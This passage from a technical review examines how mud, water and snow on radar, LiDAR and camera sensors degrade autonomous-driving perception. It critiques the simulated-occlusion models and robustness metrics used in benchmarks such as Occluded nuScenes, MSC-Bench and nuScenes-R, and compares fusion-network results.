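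The Halmstad and Volvo group also tested a working radar, using a simulator to imitate an object 30 metres away. The echo measured 58.3 dB behind a clean plate and 41.8 dB behind fresh mud, then recovered to 47.5 dB after the mud had dried for five minutes and 51.3 dB after ten. These readings already include both passes through the mud, and they correspond to 39%, 53% and 67% of the clean range. The same amount of dirt can therefore be a severe or a moderate blockage depending on how wet it is. The paper's conclusion puts the range loss from dust at 10%, which is too low, because a loss of 3 dB each way shortens the range by 29%.

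Ehrnsperger, Siart and colleagues (2019), in *Signal degradation through sediments on safety-critical radar sensors*, give a formula for water films thicker than 0.4 millimetres at 77 GHz:

loss each way = 14.8 dB + 28.4 dB/mm × (thickness − 0.4 mm)

For 0.51 millimetres it gives 17.9 dB, which is within Chen's measured range. A 1-millimetre film would weaken the signal by about 32 dB each way, so a car normally detectable at 160 metres would be undetectable beyond about 4 metres.

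Frozen water disrupts radar much less than liquid water does. Ehrnsperger and colleagues conclude that dry snow has a negligible effect and that a flat layer of dry ice is far less critical than water, although uneven ice can distort the beam. *Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception* (2021) reports no impact from an ice cover but notes that water can focus the rays in unwanted ways. A radar may therefore work under ice but fail when the ice starts to melt.

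Wet snow impairs radar because it contains liquid water. The model that Ehrnsperger and colleagues use for wet snow is valid only up to 37 GHz, so it supports this conclusion at 77 GHz but does not give an exact loss. *Development of a Millimeter-Wave Radar Hood with Quantitative Snow Avoidance* describes how wind-blown snow builds up on 76 GHz roadside radars and reduces their detection accuracy. Hinoue, Hagiwara and Tanimoto tested their protective hood with wet snow because it sticks most easily.

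### Removing one radar at random

Occluded nuScenes has three radar models. The first imitates the failure of a single radar. For each frame, the script by Kumar and colleagues picks one of the five radars at random and deletes its data:

S′ = S \ {s}, with s drawn at random from S

S is the set of five radars (front, front left, front right, back left and back right), and S′ is S without the chosen radar s. Deleting all the data from s is a reasonable way to imitate a hardware or communication fault.

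However, the fault moves from one radar to another. A broken front radar would be missing from all 40 key frames of a scene, whereas the script removes it from about eight, scattered at random. The chance that it is missing from any three given key frames in a row is 0.2³, or 0.8%. A network that combines data over time can therefore fill most of the gaps with recent data from the same radar, which it could not do if the radar had failed permanently.

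The random choice also averages five different faults into one score. Losing the front radar on a fast road is probably more serious than losing one at the back, but the average doesn't show the difference. Removing the same radar from every frame and repeating the test for each of the five would give separate scores without random draws.

This model is less suitable for a covered radar. A radar behind a thin water film still detects nearby cars, so its data is corrupted but not missing. Only a very thick wet layer removes nearly all its points. Slush from the road may also cover several radars at once, which the model does not allow.

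### Random radar dropout

The second model randomly drops 0 to 99% of the points, as in the LiDAR model, but the paper describes the deletion as affecting "one sensor". If all five radars deliver the same number of points, 90% dropout in one removes only 18% of the total. Anyone who reports a dropout percentage should therefore specify how many radars it applies to.

Kumar and colleagues say this model can represent signals weakened by clutter, but a weakened signal does not lose points at random. The pedestrian 60 metres away in the earlier example might have two radar returns. At 50% dropout, both disappear in a quarter of the frames. If dropout is drawn independently for each frame, the pedestrian has only a 0.4% chance of being missing from four successive frames. With a layer that weakens the signal by 6 dB each way, the radar could not detect the pedestrian in any frame until the distance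 fell below 40 metres.

Besides making distant objects too easy to detect, random dropout at high settings makes nearby ones too hard to detect. At 99% dropout, a car 10 metres away with 40 returns loses all of them in 67% of frames. Mud that weakened the signal by 20 dB each way would reduce the maximum range for a car from 160 to 16 metres, so the radar would still detect this one.

### Noise in the radar positions

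The third model moves each point by a random amount:

(x′, y′, z′) = (x, y, z) + ε

The three components of ε are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1 to 2 metres. Attenuation can make positions less accurate, because a radar measures weak echoes less precisely, but it mainly removes echoes, which this model does not simulate.

The vertical noise does not match the sensor. Morales and Habibi identify the nuScenes radar as a Continental ARS 408-21 and note that every point in its data has a height of zero, so adding noise to z creates height differences that never occur in this radar's output. At the 2-metre setting, about a third of the points move more than 2 metres up or down, and some end up below the road. This may not affect a network that uses only the bird's-eye view. But in a network that projects radar points into the camera image,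 a vertical shift of 2 metres at a distance of 20 metres moves the point by more than 100 pixels.

The formula applies the same average horizontal error in every direction and at every distance, which does not match how radar errors behave. A radar measures distance and angle separately, and an angular error displaces a far object more than a near one. An error of 1 degree displaces an object by 17 centimetres at 10 metres and by 1.7 metres at 100 metres.

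The formula also leaves velocity unchanged. Each point in nuScenes includes a velocity along the line between the radar and the object. If a point is 10 metres straight ahead of the radar and the noise moves it 2 metres to the side, this line turns by 11 degrees, but the velocity still points along the original line. The test therefore makes the point's position and velocity inconsistent while preserving the speed measurement, one of radar's main contributions to fusion.

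Even much larger position errors can fail to reveal how heavily a network depends on radar. *Selection, Not Fusion* (2026) added depth errors with a standard deviation of up to 5 metres to nuScenes radar data and fed the data to two networks that estimate depth from a camera and radar. The networks' average error rose by at most 0.2%, whereas removing the radar completely raised it by 3% in one network and by 155% in the other.

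### Models based on echo strength

Morales and Habibi's method, from May 2025, is closer to the physics because it starts from the signal-to-noise ratio, the strength of an echo relative to the background noise. Each 10% on the noise scale lowers this ratio by 1 dB, up to 10 dB. The software then changes the points in three ways:

1. It adds up to four ghost points per frame, which imitate signals that reach the radar by bouncing off several surfaces.
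2. It computes σ/r⁴ for each real point, where r is the distance, and reduces the result by the chosen loss. After adding a small random term, it deletes the point if the value falls below the lowest original value in the frame.
3. It adds errors to distance, angle and velocity. These grow in inverse proportion to the square root of the signal-to-noise ratio, so a loss of 10 dB makes them about three times as large.

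The second step removes weak and distant echoes first, as a real layer would. At a 10 dB loss, it can delete more than 60 points from a frame.

The deletion threshold is a weakness because it depends on what is in the frame. If the weakest echo comes from a car 100 metres away, a 10 dB loss hides the same car beyond 56 metres, ignoring the random term. If the street is short and the weakest echo comes from such a car at 30 metres, the same loss hides it beyond 17 metres. A real radar's sensitivity would not change this much from one street to another.

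Morales and Habibi intended the 100% level to represent the strongest realistic distortion from interference and sensor noise. This maximum is too low for a covered radar. Even the thinnest water film in Chen's measurements weakened the signal by more than 12 dB in total, and the fresh mud in the simulator test weakened it by 16.5 dB. A test of covered radars would need to extend the scale. It would probably leave out the ghost points, since a layer on the cover also weakens echoes that arrive by indirect routes.

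*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, from October 2026, treats radar faults as attacks. It changes the depth of radar points by 50%, 100% or 200%, adds 10%, 30% or 50% ghost points, or removes 30%, 50% or 70% of the real ones. A 50% error moves a point at 60 metres by 30 metres, far more than the noise in Occluded nuScenes. Such errors could plausibly come from an attacker sending false signals, but not from mud. The study gives no rule for choosing which points to remove, and its strongest removal setting still leaves 30% of the real points. It found that these changes had little effect on object detectors, but this does not show how the detectors would perform with a fully blocked radar.

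The models differ mainly in how they choose the points to remove:

| Model | Points removed | Other changes | Removes weak echoes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occluded nuScenes, failed radar | All from one of five radars | None | No |
| Occluded nuScenes, dropout | 0 to 99% | None | No |
| Occluded nuScenes, noise | None | Position errors of 0.1 to 2 m | No |
| Morales and Habibi | Those below a threshold after a loss of up to 10 dB | Ghost points; errors in distance, angle and velocity | Yes |
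| *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* | 30 to 70% | Ghost points; depth errors of 50 to 200% | No rule given |
| *Selection, Not Fusion* | A random share, or all | Ghost points; depth errors of 0.5 to 5 m | No |

*Selection, Not Fusion* makes its tests repeatable by using each frame's number as the random seed, so every network receives exactly the same altered data.

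The toolkit by Possenti and colleagues, which can keep a fault active over consecutive frames, also includes 26 radar faults. The group demonstrates it on radar scans from the Boreas driving dataset, so the examples are not directly comparable with results on nuScenes. The accompanying review finds that researchers have studied radar faults much less than camera or LiDAR faults. Its example of work on failing radar hardware, such as an amplifier that loses gain, concerns an airborne radar.

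### What a better model would need

Researchers could build a better model from the existing nuScenes data. They would choose one radar, cover it with an imaginary layer that costs a decibels each way, and keep that layer for the whole scene. The software would keep a point only if:

10 × log₁₀(σ/r⁴) − 2a ≥ threshold

A single threshold, estimated from the weakest echoes in the whole dataset, would apply to every frame. For the remaining points, the errors in distance, angle and velocity would grow by a factor of 10^(2a/20), which is about 4 for a loss of 6 dB each way. The values of a could come from the measurements of water and mud, so that "severe" would correspond to a known layer. If the network merges several radar sweeps, the software would have to apply the same loss to all of them.

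The nuScenes data limit how accurate such a model can be. According to Morales and Habibi, each point is the average of a cluster of detections, and the radar estimates some of the velocities by a method the manufacturer does not disclose. A weaker signal could split a cluster, shift its centre or disrupt the velocity estimate, and a list of finished points lacks the information needed to calculate these effects.

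Raw recordings would solve much of this problem, because they contain the received signal before the radar's software picks out detections. Gao, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Perception Through 2D-MIMO FMCW Automotive Radar Under Adverse Weather*, collected such data from a vehicle in snow and fog. To simulate a covered radar, researchers could weaken a clean recording, for example to a quarter of its amplitude for a 12 dB loss, and then run the normal detection software. This would also weaken the recorded noise, most of which arises in the receiver behind the cover, so they would have to add noise to restore the original level. Otherwise, the signal-to-noise ratio would stay the same and the simulated cover would have almost no effect. They would also have to add the signal that a wet cover reflects straight back into the antenna.

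Newer 4D radars would make the tests more informative because they measure height and return more points. With more points on each object, a growing loss can thin out the object gradually before it disappears. However, *SD4R* (2026) reports that 4D radar data are still sparse, especially on the objects a detector needs to find, which limits the improvement. The paper's network fills in objects by generating extra points around the real ones. If mud removes every real point on a pedestrian, the network has no points there to start from.

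Researchers could also train a network to generate realistic radar data. *RadarGen* (2025) produces radar points from camera images. A detector trained on real radar recognised some of the generated vehicles but performed worse overall on generated points than on real ones. Adapting such a generator to covered radars would require recordings from radars with known layers of water, snow or mud. The laboratory measurements so far have used plates and single simulated targets rather than traffic.

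## Measuring severity and scoring robustness

Two occlusions can be equally severe in three senses. They can have the same setting, such as an opacity of 0.2 or a dropout of 60%. They can change the sensor data by the same amount. Or they can reduce a detector's accuracy by the same amount. Occlusions that are equally severe on one scale often differ on another, so the claim that a network tolerates "moderate" occlusion means little unless readers know which scale it refers to.

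### Why equal settings are not equally severe

A severity setting has a fixed meaning only within one script. In *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) point out that severity level 3 can mean very different amounts of distortion, even within one benchmark. When they applied "Gaussian blur" from two programs to the same photograph, the five levels did not match. One program's levels are designed to make networks fail, while the other's are designed to look evenly spaced to people.

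Becker and colleagues suggest keeping each program's settings and publishing the measured change in the images alongside those settings. They use three measures. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) depends only on the average squared difference between the pixels of the original and altered images. LPIPS compares features that a neural network extracts from the two images. Structural similarity (SSIM), which Kumar and colleagues use for Occluded nuScenes, compares brightness, contrast and pattern.

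### Structural similarity

SSIM compares the clean and altered images in small windows, typically 11 pixels wide. For one window, the formula is:

SSIM = (2 × m₁ × m₂ + c₁) × (2 × s₁₂ + c₂) / ((m₁² + m₂² + c₁) × (s₁² + s₂² + c₂))

Here m₁ and m₂ are the window's mean brightness in the two images, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations. The covariance s₁₂ is high if the light and dark pixels are in the same places in both. The constants c₁ and c₂, about 6.5 and 58.5 for pixel values up to 255, keep the formula stable in dark or plain areas. Identical windows score 1, and an image's score is the average over all its windows.

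The table gives the formula's results for two windows, each with a mean brightness of 120. One shows a detailed object (standard deviation 20) and the other shows smooth road (standard deviation 2).

| Change | SSIM, detailed window | SSIM, smooth window |
|---|---|---|
| Halve every pixel value | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Blur until no detail is left | 0.13 | 0.94 |
| Turn every pixel black | 0.00 | 0.00 |

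A black patch lowers SSIM as much over empty sky as over a pedestrian, whereas blur lowers it mainly in detailed parts of the image.

Kumar and colleagues chose SSIM because they consider it a more reliable measure of lost visual quality than PSNR. They calculated the mean drop from the clean images on 5,000 random samples per camera:

| Occlusion | Setting | Mean SSIM drop |
|---|---|---|
| Dirt | Opacity 0.1 / 0.2 / 0.3 | 0.43 / 0.73 / 0.88 |
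| Water-blur | Opacity 0.1 / 0.2 / 0.3 | 0.28 / 0.29 / 0.45 |
| Scratches | Random patterns | 0.34 |
| WoodScape soiling | Random kernel, 15 to 251 pixels wide | 0.074 |

At an opacity of 0.2, dirt changes the image 2.5 times as much as water-blur. The strongest water-blur changes it about as much as the lightest dirt.

### Small changes that matter to a network

By SSIM, WoodScape soiling is by far the mildest of the four. Yet in the BEVFusion study by Kumar and colleagues, soiling masks from the same source cut the camera-only version's mAP from 35.6% to 20.9%, a relative drop of 41%. Soiling that changes SSIM only slightly can evidently still degrade a network's performance substantially.

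One reason is that SSIM averages over the whole image, while a detector's score depends on objects. A car 50 metres away fills about 0.1% of a nuScenes image, so erasing it completely lowers the average by about 0.001. Blur that removed all detail from 8.5% of the windows and left the rest untouched would also produce a mean drop of 0.074. If those windows contained most of the distant traffic, the detector would lose far more than 8.5% of its score.

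The two numbers may come from different images, however, because the studies may have used different masks and kernel sizes. If the BEVFusion study used only the largest kernel, its images may have changed by much more than 0.074. Measuring SSIM on the exact images that BEVFusion received would show how much they changed.

Other groups have tried to equalise the strength of different degradations by adjusting each to a target SSIM. *RobustSpring* (2025), a benchmark for estimating motion and depth from images, needed a target of 0.7 for blur, colour, weather and image quality but 0.2 for noise to make its degradations look similarly strong. In 140 comparisons, individual participants agreed with the chosen strengths 70% to 100% of the time. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) describes tests of image classifiers with simulated sensor faults at five levels. Before testing any network,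 the researchers calibrated the levels to a PSNR of about 25 decibels at level 1 (a typical pixel error of about 14 brightness levels) and 12 to 14 decibels at level 5 (about 50 to 65 brightness levels). They warn that a given level is still comparable only within one type of fault.

SSIM does not apply to point clouds, so researchers cannot use it to check whether a dirty camera and a dirty LiDAR are equally impaired. They could instead match the performance loss that each causes in a reference detector using only that sensor. In the BEVFusion study, soiling left the camera-only version with 59% of its mAP. Random dropout would have to remove about 87% of the LiDAR points to leave the LiDAR-only version with the same share, based on interpolation between the published results. This match holds only for these two detectors, but it is more meaningful than comparing the opacity of the soiling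 with the percentage of points removed.

### One ratio with several names

The simplest robustness score is the relative drop:

relative drop = (clean score − degraded score) / clean score

Retention is the degraded score divided by the clean score, or one minus the relative drop. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection*, the paper that introduced nuScenes-R, Yu and colleagues first average the degraded score over the severity levels of each fault and then over all faults. They call the result mean robust performance, mP_R, and divide it by the clean performance P_C:

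R = mP_R / P_C

The MSC-Bench researchers call the same ratio the Resilience Score (RS). For fault i at three severity levels, with A for the accuracy of the network, it is:

RS_i = (A_i1 + A_i2 + A_i3) / (3 × A_clean)

The mean over all faults is mRS. Beemelmanns and colleagues use the same formula in MultiCorrupt but call it resistance ability (RA) and its mean mRA. In *Repair Before You Fuse*, Thai, Ly and colleagues (2026) report the relative drop averaged over faults and severities as RCE, which equals 100 × (1 − R). All of these metrics express average retention.

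Retention can hide large differences in accuracy. In Thai and colleagues' tests on KITTI-C, the fusion detectors MVX-Net and Focals Conv-F had almost the same RCE, 14.1 and 14.3. But their clean scores were 78.6 and 85.9, so MVX-Net averaged about 67.5 under degradation, six points below Focals Conv-F's 73.7, despite its slightly better RCE. Thai and colleagues also warn that a lower clean score can reduce RCE mechanically. If a change to a network lowers its clean score from 80 to 75 and leaves its degraded score at 60, the relative drop shrinks from 25% to 20%, even though the network is less accurate on clean data and no better on degraded data.

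Retention also depends on whether researchers use mAP or NDS. When Yu and colleagues removed every camera except the front one, the camera-only detector DETR3D kept 9% of its mAP (3.3 of 34.9) but 47% of its NDS (20.5 of 43.4). The error terms in NDS cover only objects the detector finds, so a detector that misses nearly everything can keep much of its NDS. Since MSC-Bench uses NDS for object detection and mAP for map construction, its retention figures for the two tasks are not comparable.

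### The MSC-Bench ranking

The MSC-Bench researchers tested six camera-LiDAR detectors with 16 degradations. Multiplying the clean NDS by mRS gives the average degraded NDS:

| Detector | Clean NDS | mRS | Average degraded NDS | mRRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMT | 72.9 | 67.2% | 49.0 | 32.9% |
| IS-Fusion | 74.0 | 62.1% | 46.0 | 22.4% |
| TransFusion | 70.8 | 60.1% | 42.6 | 12.3% |
| SparseFusion | 73.2 | 60.1% | 44.0 | 17.0% |
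| DeepInteraction | 69.1 | 59.0% | 40.8 | 6.9% |
| BEVFusion | 71.4 | 54.9% | 39.2 | 0% |

The table shows the reversal between IS-Fusion and CMT described earlier. It also shows why retention alone is not enough. TransFusion and SparseFusion have equal retention, but SparseFusion is more accurate under degradation because its accuracy without degradation is higher.

The last column is the mean Relative Resilience Score, which compares a network with a baseline, here BEVFusion. With B for the accuracy of the baseline, the score for one fault is:

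RRS_i = (A_i1 + A_i2 + A_i3) / (B_i1 + B_i2 + B_i3) − 1

Without faults, CMT has an NDS of 72.9 and BEVFusion 71.4. When some cameras fail, CMT keeps 71.7% of its score, or 52.3, and BEVFusion keeps 64.5%, or 46.1, so CMT's RRS relative to BEVFusion is 13%. With fewer LiDAR beams, CMT averages 47.5 and BEVFusion 21.6, which gives an RRS of 120%. Faults on which the baseline scores very low therefore dominate the mean RRS (mRRS). CMT's mRRS is 33%, although its average NDS under faults is only 25% higher than BEVFusion's. MultiCorrupt calls the same measure relative resistance ability.

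### Why published scores disagree

Results from different groups can agree well if the settings are the same. At random dropout levels of 70%, 80% and 90%, BEVFusion kept an average of 87% of its NDS in MultiCorrupt and 89% in the results from Kumar and colleagues. The MultiCorrupt and MSC-Bench results for CMT and BEVFusion in fog also differ by no more than half a point.

MultiCorrupt and MSC-Bench give very different results for missing cameras. BEVFusion keeps 97% of its NDS in MultiCorrupt but 64% in MSC-Bench, which helps explain why it ranks third of five in the first and last of six in the second. MSC-Bench is harsher because it removes two, four or five of the six cameras, while MultiCorrupt drops each image with a probability of 20%, 40% or 60%. But this difference in severity probably does not explain the whole gap. TransFusion, whose clean scores in nuScenes-R and MSC-Bench are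 practically equal, keeps 98% of its NDS in nuScenes-R with only the front camera left, but an average of 72% in MSC-Bench over two, four and five missing cameras.

There are other reasons to doubt this part of MSC-Bench. With fewer LiDAR beams, BEVFusion keeps 30.25% of its score whether or not cameras also fail, as if the images contributed nothing. But in the BEVFusion study, clean images helped at every level of LiDAR dropout. MSC-Bench also reports that camera failures and incomplete echoes have minimal effects on their own, but its table shows detectors keeping only 62% to 72% of their NDS with failed cameras and 45% to 74% with incomplete echoes. BEVFusion's last place is therefore doubtful, though CMT's first place is more credible because CMT also leads in MultiCorrupt.

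Later results from an overlapping group of researchers show a similar shift. In MSC-Bench, the map network MapTR has an mRS of 55.9% over 16 degradations. *What Really Matters for Robust Multi-Sensor HD Map Construction?* (Hao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports 69.5% over 13. The same 13 degradations average only 52.9% in MSC-Bench, so the shorter list does not explain the higher score. MapTR's scores for fog, snow, blur and misalignment are identical in both papers, but its retention with fewer LiDAR beams rises from 63% to 98%. The newer paper does not explain the change. Readers therefore cannot safely compare scores across papers, even when the network and the name of the fault are the same. Thai and colleagues accordingly treat published scores only as context and base their claims on detectors they reran with the same checkpoint, samples and altered data.

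### Networks that ignore a sensor

A network that ignores its cameras has a retention of exactly 1 when they fail. Suppose network A scores 70 with clean sensors and 63 with dirty cameras, while network B ignores its cameras and scores 60 in both cases. B's retention is 1.00 and A's is 0.90, but A is more accurate in both cases.

TransFusion came close to this case in nuScenes-R, keeping 98% of its mAP under camera faults but only 40% under LiDAR faults. Adding cameras had improved its NDS by only 1.5 points, which Yu and colleagues suspect is why camera faults did so little harm. Retention can hide the loss of one sensor's contribution. BEVFusion kept 96% of its clean mAP with soiled cameras, but it lost about three quarters of the 3.8 points that clean cameras had added to LiDAR alone.

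Averaging over both sensors also distorts the result, because it depends on how many faults affect each sensor. TransFusion's overall R of 0.79 in nuScenes-R matches the individual results only if it covers four camera faults and two LiDAR faults and leaves out the test that deletes points on objects. Including that test lowers R to 0.75, and giving the two sensors equal weight lowers it to 0.71.

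### The single-sensor criterion

The standard that Yu and colleagues propose for a failed sensor, mentioned earlier, does not reward a network for ignoring a sensor. With both sensors working, they expect fusion to clearly outperform either one alone. With one sensor failing, they require:

fused score with sensor A failing ≥ score of sensor B alone

The table shows mean average precision (mAP) for three fusion networks on nuScenes-R. The last row gives the score to beat, from DETR3D for cameras alone and CenterPoint for LiDAR alone. One argument is that designers whose network scores lower should instead run a separate detector for each sensor and merge the boxes.

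| Network | Clean | No LiDAR points | LiDAR limited to 120° | LiDAR limited to 180° | Mud on the lenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFusion | 66.9 | 0 | 20.3 | 29.3 | 65.5 |
| MVX-Net | 61.0 | 0 | 17.6 | 26.0 | 45.5 |
| PointAugmenting | 46.9 | 0 | 13.3 | 19.5 | 40.7 |
| Score to beat | 56.8 | 34.9 | 34.9 | 34.9 | 56.8 |

All three networks, which date from 2022 or earlier, fail every LiDAR test. Even when they keep half of the LiDAR's view and all six cameras, they do worse than cameras alone. Only TransFusion passes the mud test, and PointAugmenting does worse than LiDAR alone even on clean data. BEVFusion meets the criterion in Kumar and colleagues' tests. It scores 50.1% mAP at 90% LiDAR dropout, compared with 35.6% for cameras alone, and 65.7% with soiled cameras, compared with 64.7% for LiDAR alone.

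The result depends on which single-sensor network is used for comparison. PointAugmenting may score below CenterPoint because of its general design rather than its fusion method, so a comparison with single-sensor versions of the same network would be fairer. A weak camera detector also makes the LiDAR test easy to pass. If the impaired sensor still delivers useful data, matching the other sensor alone is a weak standard, since good fusion should gain something from both.

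### What to report

Useful results include clean and degraded scores in points, retention, and single-sensor scores. They also need to cover the full range of severity, because an average depends on which levels the researchers pick. In the LiDAR-only results from the BEVFusion study, mAP retention averages 90% over dropout rates of 30%, 60% and 70%, but 70% over rates of 70%, 80% and 90%. Averages also hide sudden failures. MSC-Bench found that most faults reduced accuracy roughly linearly, but that in fog, detector accuracy remained stable at the first two levels and dropped sharply at the third.

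Scores by class show which road users an occlusion puts at risk. *MambaFusion* (2026) reports an mAP of 74.9% for its detector on clean nuScenes data, with 93.4% for pedestrians, 90.1% for cars and 32.8% for construction vehicles. Because mAP weights all ten classes equally, an occlusion that halved the pedestrian score and affected nothing else would lower mAP by only 4.7 points, a retention of 94%.

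Distance matters for the same reason. Kumar and colleagues conclude that LiDAR dropout mainly harms detection at long range, and they show an object that the detector missed at 90% dropout but found five samples later, when the object was closer. They give no scores by distance, so the size of this effect is unknown. Separate scores for near, middle and far objects would also show whether a car still has time to brake for the objects it detects.

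Researchers should repeat tests that involve chance, using different random seeds for both the occlusion and the training. Thai and colleagues gave the original and modified detectors identical altered data, so chance differences in the occlusion did not affect the comparison. But they trained their added modules only once for their full KITTI-C tests. If retraining typically shifted a score by a point in either direction, an improvement of about one point in a single run could be due to chance.

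## Camera and LiDAR fusion when one sensor is occluded

### The BEVFusion occlusion study

Kumar and colleagues (2025) tested a BEVFusion network trained on clean nuScenes data, without modifying or retraining it. They occluded its inputs only during testing, on the validation set. They applied either WoodScape soiling masks to the cameras or random dropout to the LiDAR, but never both at once, so the results do not cover cases where both sensors are occluded.

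Soiling reduced the mAP of the camera-only version from 35.6% to 20.9% and its NDS from 41.2% to 32.1%. With a clean LiDAR, the same soiling reduced the fused version's mAP only from 68.5% to 65.7% and its NDS from 71.4% to 70.0%. The next table gives the results for LiDAR dropout, with clean cameras in the fused version.

| Points removed | LiDAR-only mAP | Fused mAP | Gain from cameras | LiDAR-only NDS | Fused NDS |
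|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64.68 | 68.52 | 3.84 | 69.28 | 71.38 |
| 30% | 62.58 | 67.26 | 4.68 | 67.98 | 70.41 |
| 60% | 56.94 | 63.95 | 7.01 | 64.38 | 68.16 |
| 70% | 54.65 | 62.90 | 8.25 | 62.96 | 67.40 |
| 80% | 48.06 | 59.08 | 11.02 | 58.80 | 64.59 |
| 90% | 34.09 | 50.09 | 16.00 | 49.62 | 57.94 |

Adding cameras raises mAP by about 4 points when the LiDAR is intact and by 16 points when random dropout has removed 90% of the LiDAR returns. Under this kind of dropout, the cameras partly compensate for the lost LiDAR data.

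Kumar and colleagues describe the LiDAR as fairly robust up to 60% dropout and much less reliable beyond 70%. Part of this sudden change comes from measuring dropout as a percentage of the original points. Going from 60% to 70% dropout removes a quarter of the remaining points, whereas going from 80% to 90% removes half of them. It is fairer to compare successive halvings. The LiDAR-only version loses 8.9 mAP points when the share of LiDAR points kept falls from 40% to 20%, and 14.0 when it falls from 20% to 10%, so the decline does get steeper, but less abruptly than it appears on the dropout scale.

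BEVFusion meets the single-sensor criterion even at 90% LiDAR dropout. However, the camera-only score of 35.6% does not show how well the fused network works without LiDAR. In *SB-BEVFusion*, Essl, Moscati and colleagues (2026) retrained BEVFusion with a small change to the width of its camera features, then removed one sensor completely. The mAP was 66.9% with both sensors, 56.4% without cameras and 1.1% without LiDAR. The 35.6% must therefore come from a version trained to use cameras alone. Between 90% and 100% dropout, which Kumar and colleagues did not test, the fused score must fall from 50% to almost nothing, dropping below the camera-only score.

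### Random loss and lost directions

*Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection*, the 2022 paper that introduced nuScenes-R, reports the earliest results on a partly blocked LiDAR. TransFusion's mAP fell from 66.9% to 29.3% when the LiDAR covered only half the circle around the car, and to 0 with no LiDAR points, as in the earlier table. The angles in these results describe the part of the circle that stays visible, which settles the earlier doubt about the deletion rule. With half the circle, TransFusion kept 44% of its mAP and the LiDAR-only detector CenterPoint kept 41%, so TransFusion's six working cameras made almost no difference.

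BEVFusion kept 93% of its mAP after losing 60% of its LiDAR points at random. This suggests that the pattern of loss can matter more than the amount, but BEVFusion and TransFusion are different networks. Two studies allow a comparison of the patterns on a single architecture. Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, trained BEVFusion themselves and limited its LiDAR to a 120-degree field of view. Dong, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection*, removed a 90-degree sector. The last column of this table gives the estimated effect of removing the same share of points at random, interpolated from the results of Kumar and colleagues.

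| Loss of LiDAR data in BEVFusion | Share of the circle lost | mAP, clean to degraded | Retention | Retention with random loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90-degree sector removed | 25% | 69.2 to 54.7 | 79% | 98% |
| Only 120 degrees left | 67% | 66.9 to 20.2 | 30% | 92% |

The shares are approximate because the three groups used different copies of BEVFusion and LiDAR points are not spread evenly around a car. Neither problem could plausibly explain a gap between 30% and 92%. Losing the points from a quarter of the circle around the car even reduces performance more than losing 70% of all points at random.

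A detector that worked normally inside a 120-degree view and found nothing outside it would keep about a third of its score. For the network trained by Zhang and colleagues, that would be 22.3% mAP, slightly more than the measured 20.2%. This estimate is rough, because traffic is denser ahead and behind than to the sides and AP is not exactly proportional to the share of objects found. Still, the result is consistent with a network that doesn't use its camera images where the LiDAR has no coverage. After random dropout, most nearby objects keep a few LiDAR points, which seem to be enough for the network to use the images.

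Another nuScenes-R test, "object failure", leads to the same conclusion. It was unclear in an earlier section whether this test deletes all the LiDAR points on half of the objects or half of the points on every object. In discussing the results, Yu and colleagues describe a 50% chance that an object loses all its points, which fits the first reading. TransFusion's mAP fell to 34.6%, about half of its clean score, although the affected objects were still visible in the images.

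Researchers have since reported different results for this test, probably because they interpreted its description differently. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion*, report 63.2% mAP for BEVFusion, whereas Zhang and colleagues report 34.3%. The lower figure is close to half of the clean score, as expected if half of the objects vanished from the point cloud. The higher figure is close to the 65% on the dropout curve when half of all points are removed at random. If this explanation is right, BEVFusion keeps 92% of its mAP when every object loses half its points, but only 51% when half the objects lose all of theirs.

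### A dirty lens and a missing camera

Yu and colleagues also report that mud on the lens did more harm than a missing camera. They suggest that networks handle a black image better than a dirty one. The mAP scores from their nuScenes tests support this only in part:

| Network | Mud on the lenses | One camera missing | Only the front camera left | "Missing" in the summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
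| DETR3D | 14.3 | 23.9 to 30.0 | 3.3 | 14.5 |
| PointAugmenting | 40.7 | 41.3 to 45.8 | 31.6 | 37.0 |
| MVX-Net | 45.5 | 45.8 to 55.2 | 17.5 | 32.7 |
| TransFusion | 65.5 | 65.3 to 66.4 | 64.4 | 64.9 |

The figures in the last column equal the average of two cases, a missing front camera and a car with only its front camera left. Compared with this average, all three fusion networks did better with mud, and DETR3D did only 0.2 points worse. The claim holds when mud is compared with one missing camera, since mud gave the lower score in 23 of 24 cases. But the mud may have covered all six lenses. The paper does not give the number, but several lenses were probably dirty, because DETR3D scored far lower with mud than with any single camera missing. With five cameras missing, every network did worse than with mud.

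Park and colleagues provide a fairer comparison because they applied the mud masks from nuScenes-R and, in a separate test, blacked out all six cameras. Every network with results for both tests scored higher with mud. BEVFusion reached 64.8% mAP with mud and 58.8% with black images, and DeepInteraction reached 64.5% and 53.9%. Fusion networks can evidently use some of the information in a muddy image.

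Water may be different. Dong and colleagues simulated a wet lens with haze over the whole image, 350 droplets and vertical smears. They also tested images with 60% of their area covered and the loss of all six cameras:

| Network | Clean mAP | 60% covered | Wet lens | No cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 69.2 | 64.6 | 60.0 | 62.6 |
| CMT | 70.1 | 64.1 | 58.9 | 62.0 |
| MoME | 72.1 | 64.1 | 50.7 | 63.8 |
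| UniBEV | 65.3 | 61.5 | 56.5 | 56.7 |
| SparseFusion | 70.5 | 64.4 | 60.4 | 55.4 |
| DeepInteraction | 68.9 | 59.5 | 54.4 | 53.7 |

All six networks performed better with partly covered images than with none, but four of them performed worse with wet lenses than with no cameras. The difference is tiny for UniBEV and largest for MoME, the network by Park and colleagues. For each object query, MoME selects camera features, LiDAR features or both, and it learned this from examples in which one sensor was completely missing. It may therefore fail to recognise hazy images as faulty. Yu and colleagues' claim holds only in a narrower form. Some kinds of contamination are worse than no image, but the mud in their own benchmark is not one of them.

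### Failures of both sensors at once

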